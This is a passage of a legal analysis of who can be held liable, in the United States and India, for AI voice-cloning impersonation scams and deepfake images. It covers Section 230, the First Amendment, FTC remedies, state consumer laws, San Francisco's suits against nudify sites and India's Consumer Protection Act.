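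The platform's position on the celebrity advertisement is the strongest of the three. If the scammers made the video with the toolmaker's product and uploaded it, the platform is immune from liability for carrying it and, outside the Third Circuit, probably also for targeting it. If the platform's own AI tool wrote the celebrity's endorsement, *Bouck* weighs against immunity, so the platforms that give advertisers the most help with writing are the most at risk of losing it.

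### Claims that rest on the firm's own conduct

Section 230 matters least for claims that would not require a firm to examine other people's content. The Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that Santa Monica could require home-rental websites to refuse bookings for unregistered homes, because the duty concerned the websites' transactions. In 2025, the court allowed a claim against Twitter over a defective system for reporting abuse, even though fixing the system might lead the company to remove posts. The court set a limit in *Doe v. Facebook*, where it refused to hold Meta liable for failing to ban traffickers from Instagram.

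| Claim | What the firm would have to do | Does Section 230 block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The toolmaker falsely promises that it checks consent | Stop making the promise, or keep it | No |
| The toolmaker sells voice cloning without a consent check | Add a check | Probably not |
| The toolmaker keeps serving an account it knows is a scammer's | Close the account | Probably not |
| The platform's AI tool writes a false endorsement | Stop the tool producing it | No, if other courts follow *Bouck* |
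| The platform does not verify who pays for advertisements | Check the payer's identity | Disputed, but the rental case helps the regulator |
| The platform targets a scammer's advertisement at likely victims | Change the matching | Yes in the Ninth Circuit, perhaps not in the Third |
| The platform fails to remove a scammer's advertisement | Review and delete content | Yes |

Consumer Reports (2025) tried to put Meta in the more favourable rows. In a letter to the FTC and state attorneys general, it argued that Meta's refusal to take cheap steps against the worst advertisers was itself unfair, while accepting that Meta should not be strictly liable for everything illegal on its services. The argument works well for advertiser verification but less well for targeting, because a complaint that Meta shows more scams to people who have clicked on one is still about which content it shows to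 whom.

### Fraud, parody and the First Amendment

The First Amendment does not protect impersonation scams. False or misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, as FIRE, a free speech organisation, acknowledges in a defence of platforms' editorial freedom. A scammer posing as someone's grandson is not advertising anything, but fraud is also unprotected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but distinguished such lies from those told to obtain money.

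A toolmaker's position is different because it sells a tool that other people use to speak. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, told the FTC that some impersonation is protected commentary or parody. A satirist who clones a politician's voice for an obvious joke will not get the politician's consent, so a strict consent check would block lawful speech as well as fraud. The unfairness analysis should count this harm to satire, and a court might also raise it as a constitutional problem.

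Computer code can be protected speech, but courts usually treat rules about what software does more leniently than rules about the message it conveys. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function. A consent requirement also targets a function, so the government would probably have to show that the rule serves an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. Protecting people from a $9,000 theft is such a purpose. An exception for labelled parody of public figures would make the rule easier to defend, though scammers would try to use it.

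Laws that go beyond fraud are more vulnerable to these defences. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law that required large platforms to block deceptive AI-made election content, because it conflicted with Section 230. The same judge found that a companion law against distributing such content violated the First Amendment. Neither ruling undermines a rule limited to impersonation for money.

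*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a model's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She allowed most of the claims to proceed, including one under Florida's unfair and deceptive practices statute.

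Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, and it remains a preliminary opinion by one trial judge. It would be risky to build a liability theory on the idea that output is never speech, since people use chatbots to write essays, jokes and political arguments. The ACLU (2026) stressed such uses, including satire and parody, in comments on an FTC plan to police the accuracy of AI systems. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the plan would unconstitutionally make the agency the judge of which outputs are accurate enough.

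A regulator bringing an impersonation case can accept that the output is speech and still argue that a specific false statement, made to a consumer about a matter such as a medical licence, is deceptive. This power is narrower than the power to judge whether a chatbot's answer about politics or history is accurate, and most objections to regulating accuracy do not apply to it.

Platforms sometimes benefit from both defences at once. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes the theory that the more the content belongs to the platform, the less Section 230 covers it and the more the First Amendment does. A New York appeal court accepted a version of this in July 2025, when it dismissed suits over the racist material that social media had recommended to the gunman who killed ten people in Buffalo. The court reasoned that Section 230 protected the recommendations if they were other people's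 content, and the First Amendment protected them if they were the platforms' own expression. The First Amendment part of that argument is much weaker for scam advertisements, because a platform whose tool wrote a false endorsement would be claiming a fraudulent advertisement as its own speech, and the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

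## Who can sue, what they can recover and what limits the FTC

A regulator that overcomes Section 230 and First Amendment defenses may still collect very little. The amount the FTC can recover depends mainly on which provision the defendant violated, so two people who each lost $9,000 to the same scammer can have different remedies. State law sometimes makes up the difference, but states vary considerably in who can sue and how much they can recover.

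### Why an ordinary Section 5 case brings in no money

The FTC alleged that Scott Tucker's payday loan companies deceived borrowers. The agency went straight to a federal district court, which barred future violations and ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court grant a "permanent injunction". Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct. Congress had provided for refunds in Section 19, subject to conditions that would be pointless if the agency could get the same money without meeting them.

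The decision ended decades of practice. Lower courts had agreed they could make such awards until the Seventh Circuit overturned its own precedent in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC told senators in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that for forty years Section 13(b) had produced the overwhelming majority of refunds in its fraud cases. The agency accepted that the Supreme Court had read the statute correctly and asked Congress to amend the statute.

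The ruling did not affect cases over FTC rules, so the agency can still go straight to court for refunds under Section 19 when a defendant has broken one. For other violations of Section 5, it must go through an administrative proceeding and then bring a second suit. Under 15 U.S.C. § 57b, it ordinarily has three years from the violation to start either kind of case, and one year after an administrative order becomes final to bring the second suit.

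Each rule violation can cost up to $53,088. That maximum dates from January 2025, and eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) still showed it in July 2026. Agencies normally raise their penalties every year for inflation. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) called off this year's increase because the government shutdown had kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index, which the formula requires.

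### What the example's victims could recover

If the FTC found the forty scammers and sued them under the Impersonation Rule, it could seek $1.62 million in refunds for the 180 people who thought they were talking to their bank and, at one violation per victim, up to $9,555,840 in penalties. The rule would not cover the calls to the 120 people who thought they were talking to a relative. A court could order the scammers to stop making those calls, but recovering the $1.08 million those victims lost would take an administrative case and a second suit. Proving dishonesty would be easy, but the scammers would have had a few more years to spend the money.

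Some of the 120 might have a quicker route under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy statute that forbids anyone to get a bank customer's account information by lying to her. The FTC can enforce it much as it enforces a rule. A scammer who posed as a grandson and persuaded his victim to read out her card number broke that law, but one who persuaded her to mail cash probably did not.

The table compares the scammers' position with the toolmaker's. Its last two rows are based on the assumption that each of the 25 complaints identified a different scammer. On that assumption, about 160 people lost money after the toolmaker had notice, 96 of them to fake bank calls.

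| Defendant and legal basis | Victims who count | Refunds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers, Impersonation Rule | 180 | $1,620,000 | $9,555,840 |
| Scammers or toolmaker, Section 5 alone, in court | None | None | None |
| Toolmaker, Telemarketing Sales Rule | 96 | $864,000 | $5,096,448 |
| Toolmaker, if the FTC had adopted both the supplier clause and the ban on posing as individuals | 160 | $1,440,000 | $8,494,080 |

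Under Section 5 alone, the toolmaker owes no money in court, whether the FTC calls its conduct unfair or deceptive. The FTC could still take the administrative route, but to recover money it would have to show that selling a voice product without a consent check was dishonest, and most people would call it careless. The FTC's case would be stronger if the toolmaker's staff read a complaint naming an account and kept billing it.

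The penalty figures are maximums. A court must consider the defendant's culpability, its record, its ability to pay and whether the penalty would put it out of business, which is why XCast's $10 million penalty was suspended. Failed calls also count as violations, so if the scammers made 50 calls for each bank victim, their 9,000 calls would carry a theoretical maximum of nearly $478 million. That figure would be useful mainly in settlement talks.

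Without a rule, the FTC can get penalties only if it first decides in a contested case that a practice is unfair or deceptive and sends that decision to other companies. Any that knowingly do the same thing afterwards face the same $53,088 penalty. Settlements do not qualify, so the FTC could not use an order like Workado's this way. The old decisions on labels and punchboards were contested, but a voice-cloning company would say that its product is nothing like a label or a punchboard. The agency would probably have to win a contested case about voice cloning first.

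### Companies the FTC cannot sue

The exemptions in Section 5 protect the bank that sent the grandmother's money and, in most cases, the phone company that carried the call. In 2018 the full Ninth Circuit held, in a case against AT&T Mobility, that the carrier exemption protects a company only when it is acting as a common carrier. A phone company that sold voice cloning would therefore be treated like any other toolmaker. The FTC also generally cannot sue the universities and research charities that release some of the models anyone can download.

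Collecting money from defendants abroad is difficult. An asset freeze helps only if the money is somewhere an American court's order can take effect. In the debt relief case over promises to cut debts by 75 per cent, the individual defendants later agreed to hand over assets worth about $12.8 million, according to the FTC. The forty scammers, paid through accounts in several countries, would be much less likely to leave that much to recover.

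### A rule lost after nearly six years

The FTC can seek refunds and penalties from those who break its rules, but courts can strike those rules down, even after years of work. This happened to its recent rule on "negative options", which are arrangements, such as automatic renewals, in which a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The FTC published its advance notice in October 2019 and adopted the rule five years later, by three votes to two. The federal Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before it was due to take full effect.

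The court objected to the FTC's procedure. Section 22 of the FTC Act requires the agency to publish a preliminary analysis of a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives if the rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. According to Dickinson Wright's *Rule Interrupted*, the FTC skipped this step even after learning that the costs would exceed the threshold. The rule had a severability clause, which is meant to save the rest of a rule when a court strikes down part of it, but DLA Piper (2025) reports that the judges threw out the whole rule because of the procedural harm to the companies that had challenged it.

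Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) notes that the two Republican commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, had voted against the rule, yet the new Republican Commission defended all of it in court. In March 2026 the agency started over with another advance notice, the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). The 1973 version still applies, and staff estimated that it covers about 25 sellers.

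The supplier clause and the proposed platform rule could both face the same kind of challenge. Critics had already disputed the FTC's claim that the supplier clause would cost companies nothing. A platform rule that required advertiser checks would cost many times more than $100 million, since Meta's staff estimated that verifying its advertisers alone would cost about $2 billion. The analysis would add work, but without it the agency could again lose an entire rule in a single ruling.

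An executive order of 18 February 2025 requires independent agencies, including the FTC, to submit proposed regulations for White House approval, according to Debevoise's *The Federal Trade Commission Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2025). Any FTC rule on AI suppliers would therefore need approval from an administration that has told the agency to avoid burdening AI companies.

### Federal policy on state AI laws

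In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and courts do not have to accept the FTC's opinion on what Section 5 overrides. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

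The order probably changes little for impersonation scams. General consumer protection statutes cover a voice-cloning company like any other business, and a faked voice of a grandson asking for bail money is not truthful output. Laws written specifically for AI are more exposed to the order. For example, Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows a suit against anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. Even under that law, the toolmaker in the example would probably not be liable, because most of its subscribers clone voices lawfully.

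### What state law adds

Every state has its own consumer protection statute, and most let the attorney general seek civil penalties for a first violation even if no earlier rule prohibited the conduct. That makes states useful partners for the FTC. In April 2026 the agency and Maryland's attorney general settled with Lindsay Automotive Group, a chain of car dealers accused of advertising false prices. The FTC says more than $75 million in charges may qualify for refunds. Maryland will administer the refunds and the civil penalty.

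State attorneys general can also enforce the Telemarketing Sales Rule, including its ban on knowingly helping a violator. Individuals can sue under it only if they have lost more than $50,000, and no one in the example lost that much.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. According to the California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the attorney general and some local officials, including San Francisco's city attorney, can sue under the statute. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. If all 300 victims lived in California and a court counted one violation for each, the scammers would owe up to $750,000. That is far below the federal maximum, but it includes the 120 people whom the Impersonation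 Rule leaves out.

Nearly all states also let private individuals sue, and some multiply the damages. In the next table's example, the grandmother sues the toolmaker and proves that its unfair or deceptive conduct caused her $9,000 loss.

| State | What limits or increases her claim | What she could recover |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | The statute triples damages automatically | $27,000 |
| Massachusetts | Courts double or triple damages for wilful or knowing violations | $18,000 to $27,000, or $9,000 for an innocent violation |
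| New York | Extra damages are available only up to a total of $1,000 | $9,000 |
| California | A private plaintiff can get back only money that the defendant obtained from her | Nothing, because the scammer has it |
| Texas | The plaintiff must have sought to buy or lease goods or services | Probably nothing |

Proving causation would be the hard part in every state, as it would be for the FTC. The differences among state laws also make it difficult for 300 victims in many states to join in one class action. A single $9,000 claim is too small to cover the cost of a lawsuit unless the statute makes a losing defendant pay the victim's legal fees, as the Massachusetts statute does. Tripling the damages achieves nothing against the scammers themselves if nobody can find them.

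State laws also differ on liability for helping a violator. Washington's law on commercial emails and text messages covers anyone who substantially helps to compose or send a message while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the sender intends to violate the state's consumer protection act. It could cover a developer who let a chatbot keep writing texts for an account the developer knew criminals were using. As with the telemarketing rule, though, the message must promote goods or services, so a text from a scammer posing as a grandson would not count.

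The Illinois Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Zekman v. Direct American Marketers* (1998). A promoter had sent prize notices that led people to call expensive phone lines, and AT&T had carried the calls and billed for them. The court held that the state's Consumer Fraud Act does not forbid a company from knowingly benefiting from someone else's fraud. An Illinois victim would therefore have to base her claim on something the toolmaker itself did, such as making a false promise about consent or selling the product without a check.

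### San Francisco's suit against "nudify" websites

The most developed state-law case against AI toolmakers concerns fake nude pictures. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily visited websites under the Unfair Competition Law. The sites turn photographs of clothed women and girls into realistic nudes. The relationships resemble those in the grandmother's case, although nobody loses money to an impostor. A customer uploads a real person's likeness, the company's software falsifies it, and the person harmed has never dealt with the company.

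The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the website operators' business grew out of open-source image models that people had retrained on pornography. It names the operators as defendants, but not the developers who released the original models. The "unlawful" claim alleges that each operator broke California and federal laws against intimate images made or shared without consent, or aided and abetted users who did. For the sites that accepted photographs of children, it also alleges violations of laws on child sexual abuse material. The "unfair" claim alleges that the harm greatly outweighs any benefit. Neither claim requires proof that anyone was deceived.

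Several of the sites told users to get the consent of the person pictured, then accepted any photograph without checking. This instruction resembles the toolmaker's tick box, except that the nudify sites contradicted it in their own advertising, with one offering to let users "see anyone naked". The complaint alleges that the operators knew that making such images was their sites' primary purpose. That alleged knowledge makes them much more like the punchboard makers than like a company with about 5,000 honest subscribers for every scammer.

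Besides penalties of $2,500 per violation, the city asked for an order requiring domain registrars, web hosts, payment processors and login services to stop serving the sites. Such an order may be more effective than the penalties, because some defendants are in Estonia, Britain, Spain and China, but many of the companies their sites depend on do business in the United States.

The results so far are modest. Briver, a New Mexico company that had run two of the sites, accepted a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty in May 2025, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). That penalty equals 40 violations at $2,500 each, while the defendants' sites had drawn hundreds of millions of visits in a year. Some registrars had helped voluntarily, and ten sites were by then offline or blocked in California.

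By February 2026 the count was eleven. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. He expected default judgments against at least three others, all British or Estonian companies, and was still trying to serve a defendant whom the complaint places in China. Closures may not last. The complaint describes two defendants who moved their "undress" feature to a new address in May 2024 and assured customers that everything else would stay the same.

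Settlements and default judgments leave the legal theory largely untested. When San Francisco filed its deepfake pornography suit, experts said in an Associated Press report (Fortune, 2024) that it could set a precedent but would face many hurdles. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported warnings that such cases could prompt broader First Amendment challenges. A defendant that contested the case would probably raise free speech first, and a court would have to decide how much protection, if any, a fake nude of a real person deserves.

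The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 regulates the platforms that host the same images. Once a victim asks, a platform has 48 hours to remove a sexual image posted without consent. The FTC has had power to enforce this duty since 19 May 2026. The duty does not apply to companies whose software makes the images.

### From the toolmaker to the app store

In July 2026 Chiu turned to the companies that sell the apps. The city sent letters giving Apple and Google 28 days to remove 13 face-swapping and nudify apps and cut ties with the developers. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026), the letters focus on payments because the two companies take a share of each in-app purchase, and a claim about processing payments may avoid Section 230. A 2025 California law on facilitating sexual deepfakes allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation,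 ten times the usual amount.

Engadget's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026) reported that Google had deleted the five apps Chiu flagged in its store. Apple had removed three and was in contact with the developers of four more that risked removal. Most of the 13 apps were therefore gone or under warning within days, without a lawsuit. If the matter reached court, the companies could cite *Emery v. Visa*. In that 2002 decision, a California appeal court held that Visa was not liable under the same statute for merchants who used its logo to promote illegal lotteries, because it neither took part in the promotions nor controlled them. Apple and Google review apps before selling them, so that defence would be weaker for them than for Visa.

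Voice-cloning companies could face the same approach, but no state appears to have sued one over scam calls. In the best-known state case about a cloned voice, New Hampshire prosecuted the political consultant who commissioned calls in early 2024 in which an imitation of President Biden discouraged people from voting in a primary. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. The company whose software produced the voice was not a defendant.

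Private plaintiffs have got further under consumer law. Two voice actors sued Lovo, one of the companies whose safeguards Consumer Reports had tested, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices without permission. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their claims under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws proceed. The actors had an advantage over most scam victims because they could show whose product had copied their voices.

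A developer is also being sued. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that Elon Musk's AI company must keep defending a proposed class action in California by women who say its Grok model generated sexual deepfakes of them. Because Grok is a general-purpose model, the suit could test whether a developer is liable for what its users ask for. San Francisco avoided that question by suing the operators of single-purpose sites.

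## India: unfair trade practices, misleading advertisements and defective services

An Indian scam victim can take a claim to a consumer commission, a tribunal that hears complaints under the Consumer Protection Act 2019. A commission can order a firm to repay her loss and compensate her for distress. District commissions hear most cases first, state commissions take appeals, and the National Commission sits above both. The Act also created a regulator, the Central Consumer Protection Authority (the Central Authority), which can investigate on its own initiative. But most of the Act's remedies depend on a purchase, and the victim of an impersonation scam has usually bought nothing from the firm she wants to sue.

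### Who counts as a consumer

*The Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2019) defines a consumer as a person who buys goods or hires a service for a price they have paid or promised to pay. Someone who uses the goods or benefits from the service with the buyer's approval also counts, but someone who buys for resale or any other commercial purpose does not.

Suppose the 300 victims in the example live in India. The grandmother had never heard of the toolmaker and paid it nothing. She did not benefit from the cloning service either, since the scammer used it to rob her. On a literal reading, the scammer, who pays $10 a month, has a better claim than she does to be the toolmaker's consumer.

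The Supreme Court of India applied the definition of a consumer strictly in *Citicorp Finance v. Snehasis Nanda* in March 2025. According to *The Supreme Court reiterates that in the absence of privity of contract* (2025), a summary by the law firm JSA, the Court held that a person who has no contract with the firm he is suing is not a consumer. Nanda was not a party to the home loan agreement between the lender and the borrower. Verdictum, a legal news site, quotes the Court as saying that this alone was enough to dismiss the complaint. The National Commission had ordered the lender to pay 3.1 million rupees. The case arose under the 1986 Act, but the 2019 Act defines a consumer in much the same way.

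Even honest subscribers may fall outside the definition. Under the Act, a self-employed person who buys goods only to earn a living is not buying for a commercial purpose, but this exception does not mention services. A freelance narrator who subscribes to a voice-cloning service for work could therefore lose the right to complain about it.

The Act's definition of a complaint partly solves the purchase problem. A complaint about a deficient service must concern a service the complainant hired, but a complaint about an unfair trade practice has no such requirement, and registered consumer associations, governments and the Central Authority can all file one. An association could therefore file a complaint against the toolmaker with a commission without finding a victim who was also a subscriber, but it would have to prove that the toolmaker's own conduct was an unfair trade practice.

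### Services that cost the user nothing

The Act covers services of almost any kind, including banking, telecoms, entertainment and the supply of information, but excludes any service that a firm provides for free. The toolmaker charges a subscription, so it clearly provides a service. A developer with free and paid versions of a chatbot may provide a service to a paying user but not to a free user who asks the same question. A developer that lets anyone download a model for free is probably outside the definition. The exclusion matters most for platforms, because their ordinary users pay nothing.

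Indian tribunals have disagreed about whether people who use a free app are its consumers. Amitabh Thakur complained that a six-hour WhatsApp outage had disrupted his work. The district commission in Lucknow rejected the complaint because he had paid the company nothing, but the Uttar Pradesh State Commission reversed that decision and held that he could pursue it (LiveLaw, *WhatsApp Provides Services In India To Its Users*). WhatsApp challenged the reversal in the Allahabad High Court, arguing that users of a free app are not consumers (LiveLaw, *WhatsApp Moves Allahabad HC Against SCDRC's Order*). The court halted the case while it considers the challenge (LiveLaw, *Allahabad HC Stays Consumer Complaint Proceedings Against WhatsApp*). The question is much easier when the user has paid. In 2024 a commission in Ambala let a customer who had paid for extra Google storage pursue Google India,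 LiveLaw reported.

WhatsApp's reading is closer to the wording of the Act, but there is a reasonable argument against it. In *Indian Medical Association v. V. P. Shantha* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a hospital's free patients were consumers if the hospital charged its other patients, whose fees paid for the free treatment. Advertisers similarly pay for the free service that a platform's users receive. The comparison is imperfect because paying and free patients both get medical care, whereas advertisers and users get different services.

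### A shoe advertisement and a fake helpline

The most relevant decision on scam advertisements arose from an online shoe purchase. In September 2020 Tribhuvan Bhongade, an unemployed daily-wage worker, saw a Facebook advertisement in which a shop called Marya Studio offered Nike shoes for 599 rupees. He paid by debit card, but the shoes never came. Facebook showed no contact details for the shop, so he searched Google for its customer-care number and found a website that listed several. The man who answered claimed to work for Marya Studio. He had Bhongade install AnyDesk, an app that lets someone else control a device remotely, and enter his card details and a one-time password to receive a supposed refund. Bhongade lost 7,568 rupees.

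SCC Online, a legal publisher, reports that the district commission in Gondia, Maharashtra, decided Bhongade's case against Facebook India and Meta on 30 June 2022. The commission held that he was a consumer because he had paid for shoes advertised on Facebook, and because Facebook earns most of its revenue by selling advertising space. It ordered the companies to repay the 599 rupees, pay 25,000 rupees for mental agony and legal costs, and run advertisements correcting the misleading one and warning the public about scams. It refused to make them pay for the second loss, which it blamed on his contributory negligence in sharing his password.

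Bhongade paid the shop, and Facebook's advertising revenue does not show that he paid Facebook. The Patriot, a Delhi newspaper, reported that when the companies challenged the order, they said they had played no part in the sale and had received no money from him. The negligence finding is also open to criticism, because the commission itself said that online sellers' contact details must be available to buyers, and Bhongade searched for a helpline because they were missing. His complaint did not target Google or the website that listed the fake numbers.

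The Bombay High Court suspended the order on condition that the companies deposit the money with the court, according to the text published by the legal database Indian Kanoon (2022). No final ruling appears to have followed, so neither platforms nor victims can treat the Gondia decision as settled law.

The negligence finding could matter for phone scams too, since a commission might say that the grandmother should have called her grandson before paying. But a relative's familiar voice is a much better reason for trust than a number on an unknown website.

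### Unfair trade practices and whose statement it was

Section 2(47) defines an unfair trade practice as one that uses an unfair or deceptive method to promote the sale, use or supply of goods or the provision of a service. Its long, non-exhaustive list of examples includes claiming a sponsorship, approval or affiliation that the seller does not have, and using deceptive practices in providing services.

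The fake bank officer who offers to protect an account fits this definition well, because he claims a false affiliation to promote a supposed service. The fake grandson fits badly, because he sells nothing and asks for bail. The same fact causes problems under the FTC's two rules, though probably not under Section 5 itself. His call would still be a crime in India, but it may not be an unfair trade practice.

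An explanatory note in the definition matters more to suppliers than the list does. Under the note, a false statement on an article, its packaging or anything else sent or transmitted to the public counts as made "by, and only by" the person who caused it to be there. The American company that stamped "Waltham" on pen points could therefore have argued that its customer caused the statement. The maker of an AI tool has a stronger argument, because the scammer wrote the words and chose the voice. The note brings Indian law close to Swindle's position that a firm is liable only for its own misstatements. But the note covers only false statements, so a regulator could still argue that selling the tool was itself an unfair method.

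The same note could count against a platform whose own AI tool writes a false endorsement. The advertiser who asked for the text and the platform whose software wrote it both arguably caused the endorsement, but the word "only" makes it hard to blame both.

Section 2(28) covers misleading advertisements, including those that falsely describe a product or service, give a false guarantee or deliberately conceal important information. The concealment provision could help against a toolmaker that advertises natural-sounding voices and says nothing about its 25 complaints. That silence is probably not deceptive under Section 5. An Indian regulator could argue that the toolmaker deliberately hid the complaints, but would still have to explain why they were important to buyers.

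### Deficient service and the victim's bank

A deficiency is any fault or inadequacy in a service that the law or a contract requires the provider to perform properly, including negligence that causes the consumer loss. The toolmaker owes this duty to its subscribers, who have no complaint if the voices sound right. The grandmother does, however, have a contract with the bank that moved her money.

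A July 2026 decision shows how this can work. On 8 January 2023 a man claiming to be from FedEx called Prachi Dhoke and said that a parcel in her name contained passports, bank cards and cannabis. He passed her to someone posing as the Mumbai Police, who frightened her into making four transfers totalling about 693,000 rupees. She reported the fraud to her bank, ICICI, that afternoon. The bank replied that she had approved each payment with a one-time password. The banking ombudsman got her about a quarter of the money back.

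In *Ms. Prachi Digambar Dhoke Versus ICICI Bank* (2026), the Nagpur District Consumer Disputes Redressal Commission held that the crime and the bank's duty of care were separate questions. The money had gone to a small plastics trader's account at another ICICI branch. The trader had annual sales of up to 4 million rupees, but in January 2023 the account had transactions worth 28.4 million rupees, mostly within three days, and none in the months on either side. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, requires banks to watch for such activity, and ICICI produced no evidence that it had. The commission ordered ICICI to pay the remaining 518,437 rupees with 9 per cent annual interest, plus 25,000 rupees for distress and 10,000 in costs.

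The finding about the trader's account is persuasive. The commission was less convincing when it relied on a Reserve Bank circular that protects customers who report a fraudulent transaction within three working days, because Dhoke made the transfers herself, however promptly she reported them. Other tribunals have been stricter with customers. Hello Banker, a banking news site, describes a state commission that ruled for Punjab National Bank and held that customers are entirely responsible for guarding their phone, password and PIN.

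Dhoke was also lucky that both accounts were at the same bank. If the scammer's account had been elsewhere, she would have had no contract with the bank that should have noticed the unusual activity, and the Supreme Court's *Citicorp* decision would have been an obstacle to her claim. Even so, Indian victims can pursue banks, which Section 5 exempts. If the 300 victims lived in India, their banks would be the best defendants for most of them.

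### Product liability

The Act's chapter on product liability does not help victims recover stolen money. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or a missing warning, but the definition of "harm" covers injury, illness, death and damage to property and excludes "any commercial or economic loss". The grandmother could argue that her savings were property, but a commission would probably treat the $9,000 she lost as an excluded economic loss.

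If she had suffered a stroke during the call, the exclusion would not apply to her illness, and she could also claim for the accompanying distress. But a voice-cloning subscription may not be a product. The Act defines a product as an article, substance or material that may be "in gaseous, liquid, or solid state" and has intrinsic value, which does not easily describe software on a remote server. Sellers also have a misuse defence, and a component supplier is not liable for failing to warn if it gave the necessary warnings to the buyer who built the final product. A developer whose model runs inside the toolmaker's service would rely on the component rule.

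A seller is liable in place of the manufacturer if nobody can identify the manufacturer or enforce an order against it, and the definition of a seller can include an online marketplace. For example, a customer burned by a dangerous heater could recover from the marketplace that sold it if the manufacturer had vanished. This rule would not help someone who lost money to an untraceable investment scammer, because the chapter excludes purely financial losses.

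The table shows how far each definition reaches if the victims live in India.

| Part of the Act | Scammer | Toolmaker | Developer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim is its consumer | Only if he sells her something | No | No, unless she pays for its service | Disputed |
| Unfair trade practice | Yes for the bank call, doubtful for the grandson | For its own false claims, otherwise untested | For its own false claims, otherwise untested | For its own false claims, otherwise disputed |
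| Misleading advertisement | Yes | For its own advertising | For its own advertising | As publisher, with a defence |
| Deficient service | Yes in theory, if she paid him | Owed to subscribers only | Owed to paying users only | Disputed where the service is free |
| Product liability for stolen money | No | No | No | No |

### What the Central Authority can do

The Central Authority can act even if no victim has a contract, because its task is to protect consumers as a class. Under sections 18 and 19 it can act on a complaint, on a government direction or on its own initiative. It first makes a preliminary inquiry. If it finds a case to answer, its investigation wing or a district official investigates, and can demand documents and search premises. The Authority can also refer the matter to another regulator, which would be an obvious choice for an investment fraud.

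Section 20 lets the Authority make any order necessary to deal with a violation of consumer rights or an unfair trade practice, including an order to withdraw dangerous, hazardous or unsafe services. Under the Act, consumers have a right to be protected from the marketing of services that are "hazardous to life and property". These provisions are the best basis for acting against the toolmaker. The Authority could argue that voice cloning without a consent check endangers people's property and order the company to add one, much as the FTC could under its unfairness theory. The Act does not require the Authority to weigh the danger against the benefits to 199,960 honest subscribers, although a court reviewing the order would probably expect this to have been done.

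The refund power helps victims less. When the Authority withdraws a service, it can order the company to reimburse the people who purchased it. In the example these are the subscribers, so the forty scammers could ask for their $10 back, but their 300 victims would not be reimbursed.

Under Section 21, the Authority can order a trader, manufacturer, endorser, advertiser or publisher to change or stop a misleading advertisement. It can fine a manufacturer or endorser up to 10 lakh rupees (1 million rupees, or roughly $11,000), and up to 50 lakh (5 million) for each later violation. It can also ban an endorser from making endorsements for up to a year, or up to three years for a repeat violation. Anyone else who publishes a misleading advertisement, or is a party to publishing it, faces a fine of up to 10 lakh, and this limit does not rise for repeat violations.

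The Act defines a manufacturer as someone who makes goods, so a company that sells an online service could argue that the 50 lakh limit does not apply to it. A separate criminal provision expressly covers service providers, who can go to prison for up to two years, or five for a later offence, if they cause a misleading advertisement that harms consumers' interests. Disobeying the Authority is also a crime.

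Two defences limit who can be fined. Endorsers are exempt if they took proper care to check the claims. People who prove that they published the advertisement in the ordinary course of business are also exempt, unless they already knew that the Authority had ordered its withdrawal or modification. This second defence is well suited to newspapers and platforms.

### The guidelines on advertisements and dark patterns

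The Authority can also issue guidelines. Its guidelines on misleading advertisements took effect on 9 June 2022, the day it published them, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Guidelines on Misleading Advertisements and Endorsements notified under the Consumer Protection Act* (2022). According to a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's genuine and reasonably current opinion and rest on adequate information about the product or experience of it. A cloned celebrity's endorsement fails both requirements.

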